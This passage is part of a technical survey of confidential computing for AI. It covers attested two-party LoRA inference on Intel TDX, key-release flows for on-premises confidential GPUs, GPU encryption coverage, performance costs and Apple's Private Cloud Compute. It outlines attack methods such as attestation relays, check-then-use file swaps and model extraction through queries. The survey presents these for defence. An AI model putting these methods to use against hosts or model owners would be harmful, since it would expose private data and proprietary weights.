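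*Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an insider at Google could combine the two weaknesses. Suppose the servers count which apps people use on which kind of phone. The insider fills one server's batch with fake users who all report apps on Android, and adds one real person. If that person reports Reddit, the insider can tell whether they use Android or an iPhone from the length of the server's encrypted message to the next machine. The message is 190 bytes long for Reddit on Android, which is already in the server's table, and 217 bytes for Reddit on an iPhone, which needs a new row.

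Google's published software now adds a random amount of padding to these messages. The padding's relative overhead halves each time the number of rows doubles, so it is small for large tables. The researchers also propose a way to hide changes in memory use, which an insider with remote access to the host could observe. Both defences are for statistical queries, not for training models. The paper lists message timing and memory access patterns as open problems.

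## A client and an adapter owner share one cloud server

Most of the designs so far protect training, but similar conflicts arise when a company wants customers to use a finished model without giving them a copy. Suppose the drug company has adapted a public language model to find side effects in doctors' notes, and the hospital wants to use it on notes it isn't allowed to show anyone. They rent a server from a cloud provider that neither trusts. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built and tested a service for this situation.

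The company's secret is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public base model for one task. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which the Citadel++ team used to fine-tune RoBERTa-base. Alongside each unchanged weight matrix W₀ of the base model, LoRA trains two thin matrices, A and B. For an input h, the layer then calculates

f(h) = W₀h + λB(Ah),

where λ is a fixed scale. A matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, so together they contain only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

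This case is easier to handle than one with secret training code because the secret adapter consists only of numbers. Hidden code could send the notes to the company, but an adapter is only used in multiplications carried out by known software. Both parties approve the software, base model and settings in advance, so the hospital doesn't need a sandbox. A bad adapter can still cause wrong answers. It could perhaps also leak information to the host, for example by making answers longer whenever a note mentions a certain disease, since the host can see the length of the encrypted replies. Li and colleagues state that attestation does not limit leaks through traffic.

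### From connection to answer

The service runs in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX. The host stores the public base model and an encrypted copy of the adapter. The hospital and the company each open their own connection to the service with TLS, the standard encryption protocol of the web. The exchange then proceeds as follows:

1. Each party sends a challenge, a fresh random number of 32 bytes.
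2. The service hashes the challenge together with its public TLS key and some other details. It then obtains a hardware-signed attestation report that contains this hash.
3. Each party checks its report against its own rules and signs an approval, which the service verifies.
4. The company sends the key to its adapter. The service decrypts the adapter in protected memory and loads it with the base model.
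5. The hospital sends its notes and receives the answers, all over its own connection.

The hash in step 2 connects the report to one particular conversation. The service calculates

c = (p, n, K, s, ρ, w, H(L)) and d = SHA-512(c),

where p is the protocol version, n the challenge, K the service's public TLS key and s a session number. The role ρ is either "client" or "adapter owner", so nobody can use a report meant for the hospital in the company's session. The workload number w identifies the job, and H(L) is a hash of the boot log. The result d is 64 bytes long and exactly fills the field that TDX reports reserve for data from the software.

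The boot log L lists what the virtual machine loaded while it was starting. The log itself carries no signature, but TDX keeps running hashes of the same items and includes them in the signed report. In simplified form, each new item changes the hash r to

r_new = H(r_old ‖ H(item)),

where ‖ means that one value follows the other. The hospital repeats this calculation from the log. If the host has changed or removed an entry, the hospital's result differs from the signed value.

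### Four conditions for releasing a secret

A party releases its secret only if

CryptoValid ∧ PlatformAllowed ∧ ApplicationAllowed ∧ BindingMatches,

where ∧ means "and". Each condition blocks an attack that the other three would miss.

| Condition | What the party checks | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoValid | The signature on the report traces back to Intel | Write a false report and run the service on an ordinary machine |
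| PlatformAllowed | The processor's security components have all current updates | Use a genuine machine with a known flaw and extract the secrets |
| ApplicationAllowed | The boot log fits the signed hashes and shows only approved software | Start a genuine, updated machine with software that copies the secrets |
| BindingMatches | The report contains the right hash for this connection | Forward a genuine report from the real service and collect the secret on another machine |

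An automatic update during the tests unexpectedly showed how the third condition works. It changed three entries in the virtual machine's boot menu. The processor was fully up to date, so the second condition still held, but the boot log no longer matched the approved one. The verifier therefore rejected the machine before the adapter owner's key was released. The change was harmless, but a drawback of strict checks is that every update stops the service until both parties approve the new values.

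#### Why the report has to name the connection key

The fourth condition deals with an attack in which everything the hospital checks is genuine. An insider at the cloud provider redirects the hospital's connection to another machine, passes the hospital's challenge on to the real service, and forwards the service's valid report to the hospital. If the report contained only the challenge, the hospital would accept it and send its notes to the insider. The insider could read them, pass them to the real service and return the correct answers, so the hospital would notice nothing.

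Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. Including the service's public TLS key in the report prevents it in most cases, because the hospital can compare that key with the one on its own connection. The two differ if an insider is in between. The insider can't present the real service's public key, because TLS requires proof of the matching private key, which stays in protected memory. The challenge is still needed to stop an attacker from reusing an old report.

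This defence fails if the private key leaks. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used the program ProVerif to analyse seven ways of binding a report to a TLS connection during its set-up, and found relay attacks against all seven. One of the seven combines a challenge with the server's public key. Li and colleagues also use both, along with other details. Their service seems to produce its report after the connection is open, but the hash contains no secret unique to that connection, so an attacker with the private key could probably carry out the same relay.

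A key can be weak even if nobody breaks into the protected memory. Sardar and colleagues give the example of AMD Zen 5 processors that sometimes returned poor random numbers while reporting success. An attacker might be able to guess a TLS key generated from such numbers.

A safer approach is to bind the attestation report to a value that exists only in the current connection. At the start of each TLS connection, both sides contribute fresh values from which they calculate the encryption keys. Gu and colleagues' TLSLatch attests the server's fresh value. An attacker who has stolen the long-term key can still use the service's name, but can't show that the fresh value came from the protected machine. TLSLatch works with existing applications and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS* (Sardar, 2026) recommends attestation after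 the connection is set up, with the report bound to a secret that both sides derive from the connection. As of July 2026, the formal security proof for this method was still in progress.

Even a perfect binding relies on the hardware's signing keys. Sardar also describes a diversion attack, in which someone who has extracted the attestation key of any one genuine machine redirects connections to that machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes an additional proof that the machine belongs to an organisation whose premises the customer trusts.

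### Checking the files that the model actually loads

The boot log covers the software but not the base model, the tokenizer or the encrypted adapter, which are separate files on the host's storage. The tokenizer converts text into the numbers that the model takes as input. It is public, but a host that swapped its entries for "mild" and "severe" could change the meaning of a note without changing any weights.

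A program can check each file by hashing it and comparing the result with the approved value. The host can bypass this check if the program then gives only the file's name to the inference software, which opens the file again. The host can supply the right file for the check and a different one when the file is reopened. MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this gap between check and use and gives an example in which an attacker redirects a file name after the check.

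Li and colleagues close the gap by reading each file into protected memory and never opening it again. Their loader requires

H(b) = h and b_loaded = b_checked,

where b is the file's contents and h is the approved hash. The inference software receives the same bytes that the loader has just hashed. The adapter has extra protection because its encryption reveals any alteration, and the decrypted version never reaches the disk.

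In the team's tests, the loader rejected every package with a wrong identifier, hash, key or size, for each model. These tests ran on a local computer and used files that were wrong from the start. The team reported no test in which an attacker swaps a file during loading, so the protection against such a swap is based only on the design.

Disks have caused real problems of this kind. Red Hat's *confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) warns that a malicious host can still attack the storage of a confidential virtual machine. In October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) disclosed such a flaw in eight confidential computing systems. The header at the start of an encrypted disk names the encryption method, and the host could replace it with one that does nothing. The virtual machine would then unlock the disk without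 an error and write its secrets there unencrypted. Trail of Bits knew of no exploitation of the flaw. It advised developers to copy the header into protected memory first, then check and use that copy. The same principle applies to the model loader.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that when a model moves to a GPU, an attacker with access to the GPU's memory or its connection could alter the model after the main processor has checked it. Li and colleagues' service avoids this by running everything on the main processor.

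#### Checking that the adapter has an effect

The right adapter can be in memory without affecting the output. This happens if the software sets λ to zero, which removes the second term of the LoRA formula, or fails to attach the adapter to the model's layers, in either case leaving only the base model's output. All the hashes would be correct, but the hospital would pay for a specialist model and receive answers from the public one.

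Before attaching the adapter, the service therefore checks the names and shapes of its matrices, its rank and its scale. For the smallest model, this covers 392 matrices in 28 layers. The team also compared the two larger models with the adapter at its normal scale of λ = 2, at λ = 0 and switched off. The adapter changed the outputs at λ = 2, while the outputs at λ = 0 were identical to those with it switched off. This test used only two prompts on a local computer, and the service does not repeat it for every customer.

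An inactive adapter would matter a great deal, because in reference runs on an ordinary GPU, the adapter apparently raised the eight-billion-parameter model's share of fully correct answers from 17% to about 66%.

### Identical answers at processor speed

Li and colleagues ran the service on Google Cloud with three public models. The main test used 400 steps from written conversations about hotels and restaurants, and the model had to extract the customer's requests. For comparison, they ran the same models without the two-party protocol. The times in the table come from a separate set of 24 prompts of fixed lengths.

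| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | 400 of 400 | 400 of 400 | 400 of 400 |
| Time without the protocol | 1.593 s | 6.567 s | 10.803 s |
| Time with the protocol | 1.824 s | 6.837 s | 11.066 s |
| Added time | 0.231 s | 0.270 s | 0.263 s |
| From receipt of the adapter key until ready | 9.4 s | 19.2 s | 29.0 s |

The answers also matched for 100 dialogue summaries and 32 sets of meeting minutes per model. The models always chose the most probable next token, so a correct service should give identical answers. The results show that the protective steps don't change the models' answers, but they don't measure how well the service keeps secrets.

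The added time of about 0.25 seconds includes the network connection to a computer outside the cloud. It hardly depends on the size of the model, so it matters less for larger models. However, the comparison runs took place inside the same confidential virtual machine, so the figure excludes any slowdown from TDX itself.

Running the model on the main processor instead of a GPU adds far more time than the protocol does. In another test with the 400 conversation steps, the eight-billion-parameter model took 15.1 seconds per answer on the TDX processor and 0.41 seconds on an NVIDIA H20, a confidential GPU. Most of this difference comes from using a GPU at all, since an older workstation GPU without protection took 0.83 seconds.

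In the GPU test, the team checked the GPU's attestation report and then measured only text generation, without running the full two-party protocol. The test machine was in Beijing, separate from the service in Singapore. A complete GPU version would have to attest the virtual machine and the GPU together before either party released a secret.

The service can handle about five requests a minute with the largest model. This may be enough for a hospital that processes notes overnight, but it is too slow for a conversation. The model used 29.3 of the machine's 32 gigabytes of memory, so a much larger model would need a machine with more memory. Each machine serves a single adapter, and Li and colleagues note that sharing a machine among several adapter owners would require separate keys and working memory for each owner.

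### Direct checks and key brokers

Direct attestation suits a long-running server that both parties can reach, but not serverless computing, in which the cloud provider starts a program when a request arrives and stops it when demand falls. The customer doesn't know which machine will run the program and has no connection to it beforehand. *SeSeMI* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a key broker, a permanent service that checks the machines on behalf of both parties. The Citadel++ key service and Perun's policy manager have a similar role.

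SeSeMI's broker runs in its own SGX enclave. The hospital and the company attest it once, then give it their keys and rules. The company's rule specifies a model, the measurement of the program that may load it, and a user. The hospital's rule allows the same program to decrypt its requests to that model. When a new enclave starts, it and the broker attest each other. The broker releases both keys only if the combination of model, program and user appears in both sets of rules.

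| | Direct checks by each party | SeSeMI's key broker |
|---|---|---|
| Who attests the server | The hospital and the company | The broker |
| When the company must be available | Whenever the server restarts | When it registers a model or changes access |
| Number of servers | One in the tested service | As many as the cloud provider starts |
| What must stay online | The company's verifier, at least for restarts | The broker |
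| Effect of a flaw in the checking software | Exposes the secret of the party that uses it | Can expose the keys of everyone who uses the broker |

The broker saves a lot of repeated work. With direct checks, the company must resend its key after every restart, including restarts for the cloud provider's maintenance. It can automate this, but the service stays down if the company's system is offline. A broker can send the key to hundreds of short-lived enclaves while the company is closed overnight.

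In exchange, both parties must trust another program that holds all their keys. SeSeMI's broker adds only 860 lines of code beyond the libraries it uses, so a careful review is realistic. Hu and colleagues also suggest running several brokers so that one failure doesn't affect every user.

The two designs also differ in what the hospital can verify about the model. In SeSeMI, the measurement covers the program that loads the model but not the model itself, so the hospital has to trust the company to register the right file. In Li and colleagues' design, both parties approve the exact base model and tokenizer, and the service also checks the adapter's hash. The hospital can't judge an adapter it isn't allowed to see, but it should be able to tell whether the company has replaced it. A broker could enforce the same checks if the program it approves included them.

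For two organisations and one server, direct checks seem better because they leave fewer things to trust. A company with many customers would probably need a broker.

### Copying an adapter by asking questions

Although the hospital never receives the adapter, it could submit thousands of notes, save the answers and train its own adapter to reproduce them. This is called model extraction, and none of the four conditions prevents it, because the hospital is an authorised user who follows the protocol.

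*StolenLoRA* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated such an attack on adapters for image recognition. The attacker knows only the names of the categories, such as types of flowers. A language model writes descriptions of suitable pictures, and an image generator turns the descriptions into pictures. The attacker trains a first copy on these pictures, then queries the real model mainly with the ones that the copy is uncertain about or gets wrong.

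With 10,000 queries and the same base model, the copies reached 83–97% of the original's accuracy on five datasets. With a different base model, they reached only 49–76%. This is a problem for the drug company because the hospital, to protect itself, has to know the exact base model before approving it, and knowing the model also gives the hospital the best starting point for a copy.

A service that reveals more than its final answer is easier to copy. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked training protocols that show the data owner some of the model's intermediate results. They used these results for 32 examples to build a copy of a language-model adapter that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. When they used only the scores for each possible answer, agreement was about 94%. This second figure is less impressive because, on three of the four tasks, a model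 that the data owner trained on its own examples without any attack agreed with the original in up to 92.2% of cases.

Li and colleagues' service keeps the internal values inside the protected machine and gives the hospital only text. Neither experiment tested this exact situation, so the success rates may not carry over. An attacker can still train a model on the text answers. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, 2026) compares six extraction attacks on language models that return only text, along with ten defences. Hu and colleagues exclude extraction from SeSeMI's guarantees but suggest rounding any scores a model returns.

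An ordinary provider can also watch for suspicious use. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query in an attack may look plausible, but a pattern emerges over many of them. Here the company isn't allowed to read the queries, so it can't look for the pattern itself. The two parties could add a detector to the approved software that reports only that something looks wrong. They could also agree on a maximum number of queries. But a large hospital could send 10,000 genuine notes in a month, and a limit low enough to prevent copying might also prevent normal use. The company would then have to rely on a licence that forbids the hospital from training a model on the answers.

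## A proprietary model runs in the customer's own data centre

A bank may refuse to send its customers' records to anyone else's servers, even encrypted. The developer of any secret model the bank wants to use then has to send the model to the bank. This makes the bank both data owner and host, and the developer's weights become the most exposed asset because the bank's staff control the disks, the firmware and the building. The drug company took a similar risk when it sent its weights to hospitals for training, but here the model is finished and only answers queries.

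NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its 2026 reference architecture, a template for building such a system, describes the usual choices as a compromise. The bank can send its data out to the developer's online service, which keeps the weights secret, or the developer can hand over the weights, which keeps the data in the bank but reveals the model. NVIDIA's design instead runs the model on the bank's premises, inside a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI, and the speech company Deepgram with the security firm Fortanix, as users of its technology on customers' premises.

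### Separate requirements for the data and the model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, treats protecting data and protecting models as independent goals. A system can be designed for either or both.

| | Protecting the data | Protecting the model |
|---|---|---|
| What stays secret | Prompts and answers | Weights and model design |
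| Who may read it | The data owner and the program that runs the model | Only the program that the model owner has authorised |
| Checking that the program doesn't leak it | Optional, but without it the data owner has to trust the model owner | Required |

The optional check matters a great deal to the bank because the program that reads its records comes from the developer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader whose source code contains no secrets. The loader receives the weights and the model's design as encrypted data, so the developer can show the code to others. The model owner and the service provider can own the code jointly or publish it. Joint ownership would normally leave out the data owner, but it would be enough here because the bank is also the service provider.

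The bank also has to know that the running program matches the source code it read. If the build isn't reproducible, the parties can use tools to compare the compiled program with the source, or use a prebuilt version that outsiders have checked.

NVIDIA's design requires less openness. The developer builds the whole disk image for the virtual machine and keeps control of its source code. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the parties agree on signed files, measurements, network paths and logging rules, and add a source review or reproducible builds only where they need high assurance. The document also lists a malicious image from the model provider among the threats the design does not cover. A bank that accepts an image it hasn't reviewed therefore has to rely on its own network controls to stop its records from leaving.

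### When the weights become readable

The developer's weights stay encrypted until the last step of the process that NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes:

1. The developer builds and signs the image, encrypts the weights, and writes a release policy that states which measurements it accepts. It sends the key and the policy to a key service.
2. The bank's IT staff set up the firmware, the host's operating system and the GPU's confidential mode, then start the virtual machine.
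3. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number. The machine returns reports on the processor, the GPU and the image, all tied to that number.
4. The verifier compares the reports with the reference measurements. It rejects old reports, unexpected firmware, disabled security features and unapproved GPU settings.
5. The key service confirms the result and the identity of the machine, then sends the key over a secure channel.
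6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to accept queries.

The developer can also let the virtual machine write the decrypted weights to its own encrypted storage. The host never receives them in readable form.

NVIDIA divides control over the running service as follows.

| Decision | Who controls it | What the other party has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for releasing the key | Developer | The bank can't run the model on a set-up that the developer hasn't approved |
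| Reference measurements and the record of key releases | Key-release authority | Both depend on its honesty |
| Whether the machine runs at all | Bank | The developer can't guarantee the service |
| What goes in, and where the answers go | Bank | The developer doesn't see how customers use its model |
| Which events the model's software reports | Developer | The bank can't add its own monitoring inside the machine |
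| Which reports to collect and how long to keep them | Bank | The developer may get no information about faults |
| Permitted network destinations | Bank | The developer receives usage data only if the bank allows it |

#### Who runs the key service

The key-release authority is the most sensitive role in the table. NVIDIA describes it as separate from the host's administration but puts the key service on the bank's premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against letting anyone but the model owner control it if only software rules protect the keys. A bank administrator who could edit the release policy could send the key to an ordinary computer and read the weights there. NVIDIA's design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator.

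The developer could run the key service in its own building, but the virtual machine would then need an encrypted connection to the developer. The bank could see how much data passes through this connection but not what the data are, so a malicious image could use it to send out customer records. The bank would therefore prefer a key service inside its own network, while the developer wants one outside the bank's control.

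One way to satisfy both is to run the key service in its own TEE, so that the bank has the machine but can't read the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a security framework from the research organisation RAND effectively requires this for models whose theft would be most dangerous. They also warn that it is hard to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage for keys. Using a neutral operator is easier. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses Fortanix products for attestation and key management, and these can run on the customer's premises or as Fortanix's online service. The developer still controls the release policy, but the parties have to trust one more company.

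#### Logs and outgoing traffic

By default, the virtual machine accepts queries only from the bank's approved systems. NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration* allows outgoing connections to the verifier and the key service, and optionally to a store for encrypted model files. The machine may send licensing or usage data to the developer only if the contract permits it. The firewall blocks all other internet connections.

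On a government network with no internet connection, the verifier cannot fetch the NVIDIA reference values it needs for the GPU or check online for revoked certificates. The operator can store copies of this information locally, and NVIDIA's licence terms mention a product for this, called Trust Outpost. Somebody must keep the copies current, or the verifier may accept a certificate that NVIDIA has since revoked.

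NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends giving operators enough information to fix outages but not enough to reconstruct confidential content. Operators can see processor load, response times, errors and attestation results. Recording of prompts and answers is off by default. The developer has to keep secrets out of its software's debugging information, because the bank decides whether to collect it.

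### When one party's policy stops the other

Suppose a chip maker fixes a serious flaw in its firmware, and the bank's security rules require installation within two days. The new firmware changes the attestation report. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* says that the parties should test such a change and update the reference values before the key service releases production keys again. The model will not start if the bank installs the fix before the developer has approved it, but waiting leaves both the records and the weights exposed to the flaw. The contract should therefore set deadlines for both the developer's approval and the bank's installation.

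The developer's updates cause the opposite problem, because the bank decides which image to start. If the developer fixes a vulnerability in its software but leaves the old measurement on the approved list, someone at the bank can start the old image and attack it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" and advise removing an outdated enclave's access to the keys. NVIDIA's instructions for image updates, however, include preserving the values needed for a rollback. These values are useful when an update breaks the service, but the developer should withdraw them once it knows the old version is unsafe.

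Debugging is difficult for both sides. The design in NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* disables remote and interactive login, so neither the bank nor the developer can look inside the running machine. If the model crashes on one customer's file, the bank can't examine the program and the developer isn't allowed to see the file. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's profiling tool stops tracing the GPU's work in confidential mode, because its output could reveal protected data. The two sides will probably have to recreate the fault with invented data on a test machine.

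In an emergency, the bank can restart or replace the virtual machine, but this doesn't give the bank the keys or access to the inside of the machine. A repair that changes a measured component needs the same approval as an update.

A regulator may ask the bank for an audit log of every prompt and answer. The bank can keep this log in its own application, which sends the prompts and receives the answers. The attestation log shows which image version and policy applied at the time. But the bank can't record what happened inside the virtual machine unless the developer's software reports it, and a regulator would need the developer's permission to inspect the model itself.

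The developer can also disable the key, for instance when a licence expires. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test to confirm that the model then fails to start. However, NVIDIA notes elsewhere that attestation typically happens only once, at start-up, so a model that is already running could continue after the developer disables its key, unless the software checks again. The bank risks being unable to restart the model after a power cut if there is a commercial dispute or the key service fails.

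### Writing and testing a release policy

In May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), draft guidance on key release. It recommends releasing a key only after attestation, under a policy that can require an approved version of the model, current firmware and verified hardware. Knoll works for Intel, whose products the draft uses in its example. The guidance is about cloud servers, but the same checks apply when the customer owns the machine.

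In the draft's design, a key broker checks the attestation result against its policy and then requests the key from a separate key management system, which applies its own policy before releasing it. The draft doesn't suggest dividing the two systems between parties that distrust each other, but the bank and the developer could each run one, so that releasing the key would require both parties' approval. The developer would have to run the key management system, because that system holds the key.

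The draft's very small demonstration runs on an Intel TDX virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud, without a GPU, and decrypts a simple model that predicts diabetes risk from eight values, such as age and blood pressure. Bartock and colleagues write that the example policy requires up-to-date security components, but the printed policy sets this requirement to "false". It also doesn't list a measurement of the approved software.

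The printed policy therefore lacks two of the four conditions enforced by Li, Ma and Yan's service for private adapters. A developer who copied it unchanged might release the weights to a machine with a known flaw, or to a program that writes them to disk. NIST's document is a draft and the example is only a demonstration, so NIST may well correct it.

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for setting the conditions under which a machine may decrypt a model's weights. The developer signs these conditions and can withdraw access later. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the September release as a preview specification with a Python toolkit and 91 tests.

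The check is similar to NVIDIA's. If the machine passes attestation, a key broker encrypts the key to the model weights so that only that machine can decrypt it. The conditions can also require the GPU to pass attestation.

The public demonstration doesn't test any of this on protected hardware. Pogorelec reports that it runs the broker and the model's software in a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They show that the program follows its own rules, which is useful to developers writing compatible software, but not that a real machine would keep the weights secret.

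OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Even on real hardware, the broker can't distinguish a valid signature from an intact chip from one made with a key extracted from the chip. This is a serious limitation when the customer has physical access to the server.

### What Hopper and Blackwell GPUs protect

The weights are in the GPU almost all the time, so the developer needs to know exactly what the GPU encrypts. Published accounts differ on the protection provided by NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, which belong to two generations, Hopper (including the H100 and H200) and Blackwell (including the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000).

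| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic with the main processor | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted, but closed to outside access | Protected, but the documents don't clearly establish encryption |
| Direct links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted |

The technical slides *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood* indicate that the Hopper GPU decrypts data as they arrive, stores them in a protected region of its memory, and blocks outside access to that region. Schambach and colleagues also describe isolation rather than encryption. An NVIDIA blog post nevertheless calls workloads on both generations "memory-encrypted". This may refer to the main processor's memory, which is encrypted.

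The evidence that Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory is weaker than some accounts suggest. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that data stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the B200 encrypts includes only the connection to the CPU, the commands sent over it and the links between GPUs. In its reference architecture, NVIDIA promises only that the weights are readable inside "protected CPU/GPU memory". A cautious developer should assume that the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory and that the GPU's access controls protect them.

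The difference between Hopper's and Blackwell's GPU-to-GPU links is better documented. Hopper's mode for several GPUs, Protected PCIe, leaves the traffic between them unencrypted, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, which reduced the bandwidth of the links between four B200s by about 10–18% in Asad and Grunseid's measurements. A developer whose model needs several GPUs therefore has a good reason to require Blackwell.

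*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains two ways to connect a GPU to the main processor's TEE. In the first, the processor encrypts data and puts it in ordinary shared memory, called a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. In the second, the hardware encrypts the connection and the GPU can access the protected memory directly. This avoids the extra copying, but the processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. The B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested still used bounce buffers.

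### How much speed the bank loses

The slowdown depends more on the software and workload than on the model's size. The table compares throughput with and without protection. The first row comes from *Confidential LLM Inference*, the next two from Schambach and colleagues, and the rest from Asad and Grunseid.

| Model | GPUs | Workload | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | H100 | Text generation with various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
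| Llama 3.1 8B | One H200 | 128 tokens in and out, one request at a time | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | One H200 | The same, in batches of 64 | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | One B200 | 64 requests at once, unmodified software | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | One B200 | 1–32 requests at once, adapted software | Under 1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | One B200 | 64 requests at once | 1.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | Eight B200s | 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | 2.8–3.6% |
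| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | Four B200s | The same | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | Eight B200s | 1,024 tokens in and 256 out, 32 requests at once | 14.4% |

Qwen3-8B loses so much performance because protection interferes with scheduling. The software normally prepares the next step while the last token is still being copied back from the GPU. With protection, it has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. Nemotron's design rules out this overlap even without protection, so protection slows it only a little. The adapted software hands the copying to a separate worker, which restores the overlap and removes almost the whole penalty.

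With several GPUs, the remaining performance loss comes mainly from encrypted traffic between them. They exchange most data while processing the prompt, so the loss is largest when answers are short. Running MiniMax on four GPUs instead of eight reduced the loss because fewer GPUs had to exchange data, and still gave 94% of the throughput.

How the software divides a model also matters for long documents. When the GPUs shared the work of each attention layer in MiniMax, the loss grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token inputs to 14.5% with 32,000. In Qwen3.5-397B, the software did not divide these layers, and the loss shrank from 11.1% to 1.9%. A bank that analyses long contracts should ask the developer how its software divides the model, and test it on documents of realistic length.

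A bank without confidential GPUs could run a small model on the main processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports a throughput loss of 5.5–10.7% for Llama 2 7B on one Intel processor with TDX, compared with the same processor without virtualisation. The loss rose to 12–24% when the model used two processors, because the hardware also encrypts the traffic between them.

Protection also slows every restart. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers to a protected GPU at between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second in different tests, compared with 51.6 without protection. At those speeds, loading 100 gigabytes of weights onto one GPU would take 10 to 29 seconds instead of two, which is a minor delay for a service that restarts once a month.

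Maintenance may be a bigger burden than the lost speed. NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* points out that the developer has to build, secure and update a complete operating system image instead of a small application package. The tested design also has no built-in way to spread a service over many machines, so a bank that needs more than a few servers has to write its own software to start, replace and coordinate the virtual machines. For customers who need to scale up, NVIDIA suggests Confidential Containers, the open-source project that Citadel++ uses.

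## Apple's AI models run on Google's servers

Someone who asks an iPhone to summarise an email cannot insist that the model run in their own data centre, as a bank can. Apple's devices process simple requests locally and send harder ones to a service called Private Cloud Compute (PCC). From 2024, PCC ran only on servers that Apple had built around its own chips. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that PCC would also use NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud.

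Apple's users are the data owners, Apple is the service operator and Google is the host. The two companies built Apple's new models using the technology behind Google's Gemini models. Three of the new models run on PCC. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on Google's servers, and the other two run on Apple's own chips. Apple uses AFM 3 Cloud Pro for complex reasoning and for tasks in which the model operates other software.

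It isn't clear whether Apple owns the weights outright or licenses part of them. Apple presents the models as its own and says it built them "in collaboration with Google", while NVIDIA says both companies built them. Apple's published privacy requirements cover users' data and don't include hiding the weights from Google. The protected hardware probably hides them from Google's ordinary administrators anyway, but this makes little difference if Google already has a copy.

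| Party | What it can see | What the design hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their own requests and answers | The weights |
| Apple | Which model a request needs, and a few approved performance figures | Requests, answers and who sent them |
| Google | Encrypted traffic and the activity of its machines | Requests and answers |
| Relay operator (a separate company) | The internet address of the device | Requests and answers |
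| Outside researchers | Published software and its measurements | All user data |

### From the phone to the server and back

Apple's original 2024 description, *Private Cloud Compute*, sets five requirements that Apple says also apply at Google. The servers may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards. Technical barriers, not just company policy, must enforce this. Staff must not be able to bypass the protection, even during an outage. An attacker must not be able to single out one user's data, and outside researchers must be able to verify Apple's promises.

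A request passes through the following steps:

1. The phone contacts PCC through the relay, which hides its internet address. It sends a single-use credential and the information needed to choose a model, but not the prompt.
2. A load balancer, which distributes work among the servers, returns a short list of servers that are likely to be free.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation report. The measurements have to match a software release in a public log.
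4. The phone encrypts the prompt and makes the key available only to the servers that passed.
5. A server decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

This is a form of key release in which the phone decides on its owner's behalf whether to release the key. The load balancer and the relay never receive a key that can decrypt the prompt.

The credential has to prove that a phone may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. Apple uses RSA blind signatures, which let a signer approve a number without seeing it. The signer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Raising a number to the power d and then to the power e gives the original number again, if each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by N. The phone chooses a token m and a random number r, and sends

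m × rᵉ mod N.

The signer raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r mod N. The phone divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m.

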